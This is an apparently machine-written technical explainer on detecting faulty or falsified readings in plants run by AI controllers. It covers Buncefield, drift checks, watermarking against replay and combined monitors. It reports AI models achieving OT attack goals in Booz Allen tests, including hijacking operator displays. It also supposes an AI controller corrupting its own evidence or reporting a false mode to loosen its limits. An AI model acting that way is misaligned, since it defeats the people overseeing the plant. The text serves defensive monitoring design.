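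| Shared part | One event that would spoil both level readings | A separate arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A float jams | A second sensor elsewhere in the tank |
| Physical principle | Foam on the water misleads two ultrasonic gauges | A pressure sensor beside an ultrasonic gauge |
| Power | A fuse blows | A battery or another circuit |
| Wiring | Water gets into a junction box | Cables on different routes |
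| Network | A faulty link delays all its traffic | A direct wire to a separate display |
| Software | A wrong scale factor converts both signals | A device with its own fixed conversion |

A pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank is a good partner for the gauge. Water presses on the bottom in proportion to its depth, so a depth of 3.0 metres gives:

p = ρ × g × h = 1,000 × 9.81 × 3.0 = 29,430 pascals, or about 29.4 kilopascals

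Here ρ is the density of water in kilograms per cubic metre, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the depth. The result is the pressure above that of the surrounding air. At a depth of 4.6 metres, this pressure would be 45.1 kilopascals, whatever the gauge showed.

The pressure sensor can also mislead, because sediment can block it and the depth calculation needs the right density. If the tank held petrol, at about 740 kilograms per cubic metre, an engineer who forgot to change the density from that of water would calculate a depth of 2.2 metres instead of 3.0. But foam has little effect on the pressure sensor and sediment does not affect an ultrasonic gauge, so the two instruments are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount at the same time.

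Two readings from one transmitter count as one measurement. A transmitter converts a sensor's signal into a standard form and sends it to the control system. The value it sends may appear on the operators' screen, in the plant's data archive and among the AI controller's inputs, but if that value is wrong, all three will be wrong.

A monitor that settles disagreements by a vote can choose the wrong value when two readings come from the same instrument. Suppose it takes the median of three level readings, and one gauge is faulty. If the readings come from three separate instruments, they are 3.0, 4.6 and 4.6, and the median of 4.6 is correct. If two of them come from the faulty gauge's transmitter, they are 3.0, 3.0 and 4.6, and the median of 3.0 is wrong.

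Failures with a shared cause also remove much of the benefit of a spare instrument. Suppose each of two level instruments is out of order 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are out of order 0.01% of the time, or a little under an hour a year. If one failure in ten affects both, this rises to about 0.11%, or more than nine hours a year. A third instrument of the same kind would help little, because the shared failures could disable it too.

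### The Buncefield overflow

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The tank could hold 6 million litres. It had a gauge that displayed the level in the control room and a separate high-level switch that was supposed to sound an alarm and close the incoming valves if the level rose too far.

*Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards in England and Wales, describes how a petrol tank overflowed. At 03:05 the tank's gauge stuck, and its reading stayed flat while the tank kept filling. The control room had three alarms for the tank, set at successively higher levels, but none sounded because all three used this gauge. The high-level switch didn't work either. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof.

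More than 250,000 litres escaped, and a vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. The cloud exploded just after 06:01, probably because of a spark from the firewater pump. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

The switch had failed because of the way people tested it. Its lever stayed horizontal in normal use. Raising the lever set off the alarm circuit, which let staff test the switch without filling the tank. Lowering it disabled the switch, because the manufacturer had designed the same model to detect low levels as well. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the installers apparently thought it was only meant to prevent tampering and did not fit it. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in the disabled position or fall into it after a test.

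A successful test therefore showed only that the switch's circuit worked during the test. Because the lever bypassed the lid inside the tank, the test did not show that the rising lid would operate the switch. It also did not show that the switch still worked after the technician had left. The procedure needed a final step to confirm that the device was back in service. The manufacturer later added a pin that stopped the lever from going below horizontal, which is a better remedy because nobody has to remember it.

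The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called in a contractor, but nobody established why it stuck. The operations manager did not know how often it stuck because staff had not entered the failures in the defect log.

The gauge and the switch were separate devices, and no single technical fault disabled both. But the same contractor maintained the gauge and had installed the switch, and the same managers failed to follow up problems with either. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the depot depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often out of action. Someone therefore has to check whether the same people, procedures and mistaken assumptions affect both instruments,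 as well as whether the wiring is independent.

A mass balance could have revealed that the gauge was stuck. Petrol arrived at 550 cubic metres an hour until shortly before the explosion, when the rate rose to 900. Even at the lower rate, the tank would have gained about 90 cubic metres in ten minutes while the reading stayed the same. But the supervisors could not see this pipeline's flow rate, and road tankers could draw fuel from a tank while it was filling, so a balance would have had to count that fuel too.

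Later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when the level disagreed with the filling data. The EU's Joint Research Centre adds that the installed system already had a function for comparing a tank's expected movement with its actual movement. This function was apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912 on the night of the accident.

The investigation also raised the question of sensor diversity. Process Engineering's *Buncefield report targets level gauging systems* (2007) reports that the investigation board found that mechanical gauges of this type can fail in several ways, and that it pointed to the safety benefits of newer level sensors. A different sensor might have avoided the sticking, but it would still have needed maintenance and someone to act on its faults.

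### Errors too slow for a residual test

A stuck gauge produces a large, sudden discrepancy. A gauge that drifts slowly is harder to catch, because every residual test has to allow for some error. The original cumulative-sum test at the tank allows for an error of 1 centimetre a minute.

Suppose the AI controller is holding the level at 3.0 metres when the gauge starts to read lower and lower, by just under 1 centimetre a minute. The controller adds water to compensate, so the reading stays at 3.0 metres while the true level rises. The flow meters show about 3.3 litres a second more entering than leaving, which should raise the level by 1 centimetre a minute. The measured change is zero, so the residual is just under 1 in size, and the test subtracts all of it:

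S = max(0, 0 + 0.99 − 1) = 0

After 200 minutes the true level is 2 metres above the reading, and the water has reached the top of the tank. In practice, ripples might push the sum over its threshold when the drift is this close to the allowance. If the drift were half as fast, ripples would be much less likely to do this, but the tank would still overflow in under seven hours.

The table compares this test with three alternatives. The signed version is the one that caught the hidden leak in the same tank.

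| Check | Largest drift it never detects | Time until the level is 2 metres off |
|---|---|---|
| Original cumulative-sum test | 1 cm a minute | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Signed test with a smaller allowance | 0.45 cm a minute | 7 hours 24 minutes |
| Best possible balance with flow meters accurate to 1% | 0.13 cm a minute | About 26 hours |
| Comparison with the pressure sensor, with an alarm at a 10 cm difference | None, if the pressure sensor stays accurate | The alarm comes first |

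A better balance delays the overflow but does not prevent it, because a balance checks only how fast the level changes. The pressure sensor measures the level itself. At a drift of 1 centimetre a minute, the two instruments differ by 10 centimetres after ten minutes. At 0.13 centimetres a minute, they take about 77 minutes to differ by that much. The error stays far below 2 metres, however slow the drift.

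Urbina and colleagues proposed a measure for comparing detectors on this kind of error. It relates the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time to the average time between false alarms. If two detectors both average one false alarm a day, the better one allows less undetected deviation.

The usual measure, the share of attacks detected, is not useful here because the researchers assume an attacker who knows the detector's threshold and always stays below it, so the share is always zero. Lowering the threshold still limits the damage, because it forces the attacker to stay closer to the plant's true behaviour. An accidental drift would rarely follow the worst possible path, so the most damage this attacker could do is an upper limit for ordinary faults that stay below the threshold.

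Real plants give the most reliable count of false alarms, but nobody can safely attack one to find the largest deviation that would go undetected. Researchers can run any attack in a simulation, but the false alarms there are less realistic. They therefore used a testbed, simulations and network recordings from a large US water facility with more than 100 programmable logic controllers.

In the recordings from the water facility, a model of one signal left less room for hidden deviation when it also used a second, closely related signal, assuming the attacker could alter only one of them. The pressure sensor brings the same benefit to the tank, under the same condition.

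Their simulation of a power grid showed why false readings deserve more attention than false commands. When an attacker altered the commands to a generator, a controller that responds to accumulated error eventually brought the grid's frequency back to its target, although the deviation could be large at first. When the attacker altered the frequency reading, the lasting error was as bad as with a simpler controller. A controller can correct for a faulty actuator if its sensor is accurate, but a false reading makes it steer towards the wrong state.

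If all the plant's data is false, no check that relies only on that data can detect the attack. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can keep the residual at zero while driving the plant into any state. Monitoring therefore needs at least one measurement that the attacker cannot alter.

### Deliberately falsified readings

The best-known case of falsified plant measurements is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at a uranium-enrichment plant in Iran by changing their speed, while the operators saw normal readings.

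In October 2026, the US consulting firm Booz Allen published the results of tests of AI models against an isolated industrial control system in its laboratory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight goals the company set. In one test, a model replaced the contents of the operators' displays with a full-screen image. The models needed human approval before any physical action.

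The same model also recognised that it could send commands to equipment and falsify the displays at the same time. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, points out that the model inferred this ability and that the test did not show false process values deceiving an operator. This matters because anyone in the control room would notice a screen takeover, but a plausible false reading, such as a level of 3.0 metres, would not stand out. Still, the tests are good evidence that a display and the control system behind it can fail together. The article also recommends independent measurements because a manufacturer may need them after an intrusion to show which batches it made correctly.

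An AI controller can create the same problem without an intruder. If a faulty or misbehaving controller has permission to change displays, alarm settings or stored readings, it could corrupt the evidence people use to check it. At Buncefield, everyone in the control room could change the gauge system's alarm settings. The investigators found no sign that this contributed to the accident, but an AI controller should not have the same access. The pressure sensor's readings should go to a display and an archive that the AI controller cannot write to.

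### Test signals added to commands

Old readings are particularly useful for hiding an attack because they were once genuine and may agree with each other. Physical watermarking tests whether readings are current. The control system adds small, secret random changes to its commands and checks whether the plant's measurements reflect them.

Suppose the system adds or subtracts 1 litre a second from the tank's inflow, choosing at random every minute. Each change should raise or lower the level by an extra 0.3 centimetres in that minute. The monitor calculates:

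c = average of (w × d)

Here w is the expected effect of the random change, either +0.3 or −0.3 centimetres, and d is the measured change in level minus the change expected without the watermark. If the readings are current, c should be close to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they are an old recording, w and d are unrelated and c should be close to zero.

If ripples and meter noise have a standard deviation of 0.6 centimetres a minute, the monitor needs about 36 minutes of readings to separate the two cases by three standard deviations. Doubling the random changes to 2 litres a second reduces the time to about 9 minutes but disturbs the process more.

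*An Online Detection Framework for Cyber Attacks on Automatic Generation Control* (2017) applies the method to power generators and explains that it still works if an attacker knows how the system chooses the random changes, as long as the actual values stay secret. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) proves that a malicious sensor can stay undetected only if the average square of the distortion it adds shrinks to zero over time. This guarantee assumes that the actuators have not been compromised, and it applies in the long run, so it does not show that an alarm will come before a particular tank overflows.

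Researchers have tested watermarking on physical equipment. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) describes demonstrations on a laboratory transport system and later on a real autonomous vehicle. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to vary the watermark's strength, keeping the random changes small in normal operation and increasing them when the detector finds stronger signs of an attack. The researchers tested it on an emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller, a simulated mechanical system and a physical stepper motor. It detected replayed readings faster than the watermarks they compared it with, and with less loss of control performance.

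Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) tested a learned controller, which is closer to the AI systems now entering plants. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, they simulated a robot arm that uses camera images to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm. No simple equation predicts camera images, so they trained a neural network to predict a compressed version of the next images from the current image and the commands. The detector compares this prediction with the images that arrive.

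According to their analysis, replaying a recording from a period much like the present does not change the average prediction error. The replay makes the errors more widely spread only if there is a watermark, because the old images reflect old random changes rather than the current ones. Without a watermark, the detector cannot distinguish the replay from normal operation.

There is therefore good evidence that watermarking can detect replayed readings, but it comes from simulations, a motor and a vehicle rather than from gas plants or water networks. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) notes that a watermark disturbs the plant and inevitably affects control. Ordinary monitoring does not have this drawback. In the tank, a new random value every minute could mean up to 1,440 extra valve adjustments a day. Some designs apply the watermark only at intervals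 to reduce the disturbance. Aftabi and colleagues add that their method needs data from normal operation, tuning for each process and a safe limit on the watermark's strength.

A watermark can show that a reading is live, but not that it is accurate. A frozen gauge would fail the check because its reading would not respond to the random changes. The gauge that reads 1.6 metres too low would pass, and a slowly drifting one could too. Watermarking is most useful where somebody might replace the readings, but the plant still needs a second sensor.

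### Reading electrical signals at the instrument

Engineers can also look for false readings by measuring an instrument's electrical signal before it enters the control system. Many instruments send their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If 4 milliamps represents an empty tank and 20 represents a level of 5 metres, a level of 3.0 metres gives:

4 + 16 × (3.0 / 5.0) = 13.6 milliamps

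Suppose a separate device on this wire measures 18.7 milliamps, which corresponds to 4.6 metres, while the operators' screen shows 3.0 metres. The mismatch comes from something between the wire and the screen, which could be an intruder, a software fault or a wrong scale factor, and not from the gauge. Every detector tested on the simulated BATADAL water network handled one attack badly. The attackers altered a level reading on its way to a controller, so the same comparison could have exposed them.

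But if the gauge is jammed at 3.0 metres, it sends 13.6 milliamps to both the control system and the separate device. Even if the device has its own power, network and software, it relies on the same sensor. It can therefore show whether the control system received and displayed the signal correctly, but not whether the signal matches the actual water level.

A raw signal is only as reliable as the sensor that produced it, and vendors do not always make this clear. WWT, a technology reseller promoting a product of this kind, correctly says that a network monitor cannot confirm what happened to a valve or a pump. But it also calls the comparison of physical signals with the control system's data "a source of truth", and it gives no test results.

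Researchers have explored other signals that are difficult to falsify. Nijsse and colleagues mention methods that monitor a sensor's noise. Small fluctuations in a genuine reading can form a recognisable pattern, and a change in that pattern may mean that the data now come from somewhere else. *CyFence* (2025) cites a 2020 paper on using the power consumption of industrial robots to detect replayed data. Similarly, if the tank's inlet flow read zero while a separate meter showed the pump drawing its usual power, the flow reading would be suspect, although a closed valve or a blocked pipe might also explain the mismatch.

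Installing separate devices on every wire in a refinery would cost a lot and add equipment to maintain. Engineers can start with the readings that could conceal a dangerous state, which for the tank means the level. A pressure sensor with its own wire and display would expose a jammed gauge, a slow drift or a false value on the network, provided somebody tests it and puts it back into service afterwards.

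## Combining model and process signals in one design

In a combined design, engineers start from the damage they want to prevent and work back to the signals that would warn of it. If they instead choose each monitor because its data are already available, a plant can have a drift test, a mass balance and a second level sensor and still have faults that none of them would detect.

### From hazards to signals

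Besides overflowing, the tank can run dry and leave customers without water. At a level of 3.0 metres, it holds 60 cubic metres. If the inflow stops, the tank empties in 50 minutes at an outflow of 20 litres a second, or in about 21 minutes at a peak demand of 48 litres a second. If an operator needs 15 minutes to reach the site and open a bypass, the alarm has to come within 35 minutes in ordinary hours and within about 6 at the peak. A monitor that needs half an hour of data is therefore fast enough for most of the day but too slow at the peak.

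Engineers then list the faults that could empty the tank and assign at least one signal to each:

| Fault | Assigned signal | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Level gauge reads too high, so the AI controller adds too little water | Gauge against pressure sensor | Two independent level measurements |
| Level reading changes on its way to the AI controller | Received input against plant record | AI log and plant archive |
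| Inlet valve sticks nearly closed | Command against valve position | AI log and position sensor |
| Demand forecast is far too low | Forecast against metered outflow | AI log and outlet meter |
| Tank leaks below the waterline | Signed mass-balance test | Both flow meters and the gauge |
| Server loads an old model | Fingerprint comparison | Fingerprint of the approved version |

Half of these signals need data from both the model and the plant. A signal doesn't count as protection against a fault that would also corrupt the signal. For instance, the mass balance uses the level gauge, so it can't be the only protection against a constant error in that gauge. A fault with no usable signal usually requires another instrument.

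No list of faults will be complete. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a separate detector for each of two kinds of robot failure, and acknowledges that these may not cover every failure. General tests such as an out-of-distribution score or principal component analysis are therefore worth keeping for faults that nobody anticipated, although their alarms give less information about the cause.

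### Comparing the model's records with the plant's

Three of the most useful checks are impossible with data from one side alone.

One check compares the input that the AI controller received with the plant's own record of the same reading. If the AI log has a level of 3.0 metres at 10:00 and the archive beside the instrument has 4.6, something between the two changed the value. An intruder could cause this, but so could ordinary data handling. At the buildings where Luo and colleagues tested their chiller controller, some sensors used different units from the limits engineers had written for them. When a reading was missing, the software could also fill the gap with an earlier one, which looks like any other value unless the log marks it.

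This comparison could probably have exposed the BATADAL attack in which a false tank level reached a controller. That is an inference, since the public data contain no record of what the controller received and nobody has run the test. It also assumes that the attacker can't alter the controller's log. The comparison can't detect an error in the gauge itself.

Another check follows the AI's command to the actuator. Suppose the inlet valve passes 50 litres a second when fully open and proportionally less when partly closed. Flows are in litres a second:

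| AI output | Setpoint in force | Valve position | Measured inflow | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 60% | 30 | No fault between command and flow |
| 60 | 50 | 100% | 50 | Software trimmed an impossible command |
| 30 | 24 | 48% | 24 | A person or another program changed the setpoint |
| 30 | 30 | 20% | 10 | The valve is stuck |
| 30 | 30 | 100% | 18 | Blocked pipe, weak pump or faulty meter |

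An alarm that reported only "inflow too low" would fit both of the last two rows, and an engineer would have to work out which one applied. The valve light at Three Mile Island showed only the command sent to the valve, so it could not have distinguished between any of these cases.

The trimmed command deserves an alarm of its own, even though the plant is behaving correctly. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), a proposal for AI control of data centres, replaces any unsafe action a with the nearest permitted one:

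a_safe = the permitted action a′ that minimises ‖a′ − a‖

For the tank, this changes the model's command from 60 to 50 litres a second. The distance between a and a_safe, here 10 litres a second, measures how far the command was from a permitted one.

The remaining check is whether a command had its expected effect. Suppose the AI controller sends a command to raise the inflow to 50 litres a second while 20 are leaving. Over the controller's three-minute interval, the level should rise 27 centimetres. A monitor can compare the rise predicted by the model, the rise calculated by mass balance from the measured flows, and the rise shown on the gauge. If the model predicted 12 centimetres but the balance and the gauge both give 27, the model is wrong. If the model and the balance both give 27 but the gauge shows 6, the likely causes are a leak or a faulty instrument. If the model predicted 27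 but the balance and the gauge both give 6, the extra water never arrived, and the fault is probably in the valve or the pump.

A small average prediction error doesn't show that the model can predict the effects of its own commands. Luo and colleagues found that an early version of their model often predicted from the plant's state alone, without using the proposed action. Its error was still low because the rule-based controller that produced most of the data seldom varied its actions. They caught this by taking a recorded state, changing one action and comparing the change in the prediction with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers should use more energy than running one at a cooling load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. They built a few dozen such relations into a test, and the average score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

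The same test works for the tank. An engineer gives the model one state and two possible inflows, 20 and 30 litres a second. The predicted levels after three minutes should differ by 9 centimetres. If they are the same, the model's prediction does not depend on the inflow it commands.

### Clocks, versions and operating modes

All of these comparisons need readings from the same moment. Suppose the AI controller raises the inflow from 20 to 50 litres a second and its clock runs two minutes behind the plant's. In the combined record, the valve appears to respond two minutes late and the level appears to be 18 centimetres lower than the command implies, even though only the clock is wrong. Engineers should synchronise every computer to one time source and record both when the instrument measured each input and when the AI controller received it.

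Data that arrive at different rates also need a common time step. In *Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Based on Cross-Domain Representation Learning*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined sensor readings with network traffic from the SWaT water-treatment testbed. The sensors produced one reading a second, while packets crossed the network at irregular times. For each device, they counted the packets sent and received every second and added up the data sent, so that both sources had one set of values per second.

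Each record also needs the model version, the plant's operating mode (such as start-up, overnight filling or maintenance), and any recent software changes, sensor recalibrations or equipment maintenance. Someone who sees a sudden change in a residual needs this information to check whether one of these events explains it. During the chiller experiments, engineers several times changed the software that turned the AI's actions into equipment commands, and recalibrating a temperature sensor made its readings jump. Cleaning a heat exchanger can also improve a chiller's efficiency at once.

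The record is easier to interpret when the model changes less often. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day. In *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026) instead propose software that adapts the controller only when a statistical test shows that the performance of the whole control loop has deteriorated. Their method is for controllers that plan ahead with a model of the process, and they tested it in a detailed simulation of a district heating system. On a real plant, somebody should check the equipment before the adaptation starts, because adapting to a worn part can hide the wear, just as daily retraining can.

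What counts as normal depends on the operating mode. Some chiller plants can cool water without their compressors in cold weather, and this mode has different actions and limits from running the compressors. At the tank, the inlet might make waves during the overnight fill, raising the standard deviation of the mass-balance residual to 0.6 centimetres a minute, from 0.2 during the day. Thresholds set at three standard deviations would then be 1.8 centimetres a minute at night and 0.6 during the day. If engineers used the night threshold around the clock, they could miss a daytime leak of 3.3 litres a second, which produces a residual of 1 centimetre a minute.

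The monitor should work out the mode from plant measurements or get it from the operators. If it gets the mode from the AI controller, a faulty controller that reports "overnight fill" at noon will loosen its own limits.

### Testing with injected faults

The easiest test is to alter recorded data. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues tested the residuals for BATADAL this way, shifting continuous signals by half their standard deviation and inverting on/off signals. But an altered recording can't show how the AI controller would react to the fault. To see that, engineers have to run the controller in a simulator and inject the fault there.

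*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for AI control of liquid cooling in data centres, describes how to move a controller from simulation to a real plant. Engineers develop the controller and its safety limits in simulation, then test them with real control hardware. The AI then runs in shadow mode, where it receives live data and computes commands, but the software only logs them and compares them with those of the existing controller. The AI takes control in phases only after this stage.

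Shadow mode is a good way to count false alarms from input checks, since the inputs are real. It is of little use for the other two comparisons. Nobody carries out the AI's commands, so there is no valve movement to compare them with and no effect to measure. Engineers have to set the thresholds for these comparisons again once the AI is in control, and will probably see some results they didn't anticipate.

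The number of tests matters too. If a monitor detects 29 out of 29 independent injected faults of one kind, engineers can be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of them. If it detects five out of five, they can be 95% confident only that it detects at least about 55%. These figures apply to faults like the injected ones, which may be easier to detect than the faults that actually occur.

### What an alarm is worth

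Suppose a fault occurs in 1 shift in 1,000. A model-level monitor detects 80% of faults and gives a false alarm in 5% of normal shifts. A process-level monitor detects 90% of faults and gives a false alarm in 2% of normal shifts. The rates are invented, but both monitors would look respectable in a published comparison.

If their errors are independent, requiring both alarms detects 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of faults, with false alarms in 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of normal shifts. Accepting either alarm misses only the faults that both monitors miss, so it detects 1 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 98%. Its false alarms rise to 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9%. Over 100,000 shifts, 100 of them with a fault, this gives:

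| Rule | Faults detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level monitor alone | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| Process-level monitor alone | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| Either alarm | 98 | 6,893 | 1.4% |
| Both alarms | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| Both alarms, with half of the process monitor's false alarms shared | 72 | 999 | 7% |

The 42% figure depends heavily on the two monitors' false alarms being independent. In the last row, half of the process monitor's false alarms coincide with false alarms from the model monitor. Both monitors then sound in 1% of normal shifts instead of 0.1%, and the share of these joint alarms that are true falls to about 7%. Such overlap could easily happen at a plant, because a start-up produces unusual inputs and disturbs the physical balances at the same time, and one noisy gauge can feed both monitors.

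*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports how two detectors performed on 1,002 runs of language-model agents with injected faults. An echo state network, a type of recurrent neural network, flagged 645 of the runs, and a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance flagged 429. If their errors were independent, about 204 runs would have escaped both detectors. In fact 300 did, probably because some faults are hard for any detector to catch. Both are model-level detectors, so a model monitor and a process monitor may miss fewer of the same faults, but it would be unwise to assume that their errors are independent.

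Engineers can measure fairly quickly how often both monitors give a false alarm in the same shift. At three shifts a day, 100 days of normal operation provide 300 shifts, in which the model monitor should give about 15 false alarms and the process monitor about 6. If the false alarms are independent, the expected number of shifts with both is 0.3. If half of the process monitor's false alarms are shared, the expected number is 3. Three such shifts in 100 days would be strong evidence against independence.

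Whether an alarm justifies stopping the plant also depends on the costs. If a stop would fully prevent the damage, it pays when

damage / cost of stopping > (1 − p) / p

where p is the share of alarms that are true. At 42%, a stop is worthwhile if the damage would cost more than 1.4 times as much as the stop. At 7%, the ratio has to exceed about 14, and at 1.4%, about 70. Sending someone to look at a gauge costs very little by comparison, so it can be worthwhile even when 70 alarms in 71 are false.

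An alarm from either monitor should therefore prompt a check, and agreement between them can justify stopping the process or removing the AI from control. But agreement must not be a condition for every stop, because requiring it would miss 28 faults in 100, including those that leave the model's data looking normal. The float switch at 4.5 metres should close the inlet whatever the model-level monitor shows. A mismatch between the running model's fingerprint and the approved one doesn't need confirmation from the plant either, because the check compares exact values rather than relying on a statistical threshold.

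The alarm must also show which comparison failed. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* recommends logging each signal separately from the score that triggers the alarm, because a merged score hides the type of inconsistency. Merging also didn't improve detection in its test on 700 normal and 5,250 altered stretches of simulated robot movement. Disagreement with a learned model had an AUROC of 0.982 by itself, while a merged score that took the largest of several signals had 0.957.

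### The load on operators

The either-alarm rule gives about one false alarm every 14 or 15 shifts, which is no trouble at a single tank. A plant with 300 similar loops would get about 21 every shift. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery*, EEMUA, an association of equipment users, advises that an operator should receive no more than one alarm every 10 minutes in steady operation. That is 48 in an eight-hour shift. If one operator handled all 300 loops, false alarms from the new monitors alone would account for more than two-fifths of that limit.

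Many plants have little room for more alarms. The Petromidia refinery in Romania used to generate more than 2 million alarms a month in normal operation, or about 46 a minute. Engineers used software from the automation company Emerson to find the alarms that sounded most often, stayed on permanently or switched rapidly on and off. They reviewed alarm limits and priorities separately for steady operation, start-up and disturbances, and the total fell below 50,000 a month.

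These are Emerson's figures, and Emerson sells the software. Even 50,000 alarms a month is more than one a minute, so the refinery would need about a dozen operator positions sharing them equally to meet the guidance on average. Still, a reduction of more than 95% suggests that operators didn't need most of the original alarms. They would probably have missed a new monitor's alarms among so many.

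The project also extended alarm record storage from four or five days to nearly two months. A combined design needs at least that much, because five days of records would be too short to show that two monitors always raise false alarms together after monthly maintenance.

### Experiments that combine sources

No published test appears to compare model-level, process-level and combined monitoring on a plant run by an AI controller. A fair test would inject the same faults for all three, with the controller reacting to them, and allow each the same rate of false alarms. The available evidence comes from a conventional water plant and from robots.

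Zhan and colleagues worked with the water plant. For each of SWaT's 51 sensors and actuators, they combined the physical reading with the device's network traffic. A neural network learned relations between devices from both sources, then predicted the next physical and network values separately. Large prediction errors triggered an alarm. The researchers compared it with nine other detectors, and the strongest of these was GDN, a graph neural network that learns relations between sensors:

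| Detector | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined sensor and network data | 84.7% | 85.1% | 3.1% | 84.9% |
| GDN | 64.9% | 99.5% | 10.7% | 78.6% |

The combined detector has a better F1 than GDN, but it misses more attack steps. The test set had 34,201 time steps, about a sixth of them during attacks. Based on the published rates, the combined detector wrongly flagged about 2,200 fewer normal steps than GDN and missed about 800 more attack steps. An operator who has to investigate every alarm might accept the extra misses, but they might be too dangerous for an operator protecting a tank of petrol.

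It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the network data, because the study didn't test the same neural network on sensor readings alone. Removing its attention mechanism, which gives some neighbouring devices more weight than others, lowered F1 by 6.5 points. That is slightly more than its whole lead over GDN, so the lead could come from the neural network's design. The researchers also chose the training settings by comparing F1 scores, apparently on the attack data, which may have inflated the result slightly.

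The study provides even less evidence about AI control. Conventional controllers ran SWaT, so there was no model whose inputs, uncertainty or version could be monitored. The network data included the number and size of packets but not the values inside them. A false level reading of 3.0 metres takes up as much space in a packet as a true reading of 4.6 metres, so the study did not test comparing received inputs with plant records.

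Unlike SWaT, robot experiments include a learned controller. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) tested a monitor called Sentinel, which checks both the model and the robot's behavior and raises an alarm if either check detects a problem. The robot plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and plans again. The model-level check measures whether successive plans agree where they overlap. The behavior check uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress.

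The combination helped most when the robot confidently did the wrong thing. In simulated tasks where most failures were of this kind, the check on the plans caught 44% of failures. Adding the video monitor brought Sentinel's detection rate to 93% and increased the false-positive rate by 7%. A robot that keeps putting an object in the wrong place resembles an AI controller that keeps overfilling a tank, because the outputs are consistent and the mistake is visible only in the physical result.

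In other tests the second monitor added little. In a simulated box-closing task, the check on the plans caught 99% of failures and classified 96% of runs correctly. The two monitors together caught every failure, but extra false alarms lowered accuracy to 91%. In a test with a real robot pushing a chair, ten runs succeeded and ten failed. The video monitor alone caught nine of the failures with no false alarms, while the combination caught all ten with one false alarm, so each classified 19 of the 20 runs correctly. A second monitor is most valuable where the existing one is weak, which is a reason to assign monitors separately for each type of fault.

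*ReAP* compares two signals, separately and combined. A detector uses camera images to detect whether the robot is already failing, and a predictor predicts whether the robot's next proposed action would lead to failure. With the robot model OpenVLA, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs with no alarm) was 0.744 for the detector, 0.764 for the predictor and 0.770 when either could raise the alarm. Combining the signals improved timing more than accuracy. When missed failures are counted as alarms at the end of the run, the average alarm came 45% of the way through a failed run with the detector, 41% with the predictor and 33% with both.

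The same tests included the monitor from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, which raises an alarm only when observations are unusual and actions are uncertain. Its balanced accuracy was higher, at 0.808, but its average alarm came 81% of the way through a run. The two systems differ in more than how they combine signals, because ReAP also learned from failed runs, but the result still fits the arithmetic. Requiring both signals makes an alarm more credible but often delays it. At the tank, an alarm that comes 81% of the way to an overflow may leave too little time to act.

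Another option is to train a statistical model to weigh the two detectors' scores, as the researchers did for the language-model agents. Its AUROC averaged 0.826 over eight datasets, against 0.802 and 0.807 for the separate detectors. But on seven of the eight, it did no better than the better single detector. The researchers recommend it when nobody knows in advance which conditions the monitor will face. An engineer who knows the plant and its likely faults can often choose better.

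### Google's cooling controllers

Google's data centres provide an early example of combining model uncertainty with plant limits. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to operators, who found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the successor, which controlled the cooling directly.

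Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The data centre's control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits. Another program monitored the plant continuously for breaches, and conventional rules could take over if needed.

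Luo and colleagues adapted this method for the chillers in two building complexes and published the details. They trained ten neural networks on the same data, with different random starting points. For each proposed action, the networks predicted the measurements that had limits, and the controller kept the action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

Here μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, u is the limit and α sets the degree of caution, which was 1 in the experiments. The plant has to stay further from its limit when the networks disagree more. Suppose the limit on the supply water is 45 °F (7.2 °C) and the average prediction is 44.2 °F. If σ is 0.5 °F, the result is 44.7 °F and the action is acceptable. If σ is 1.0 °F, the result is 45.2 °F and the controller discards the action.

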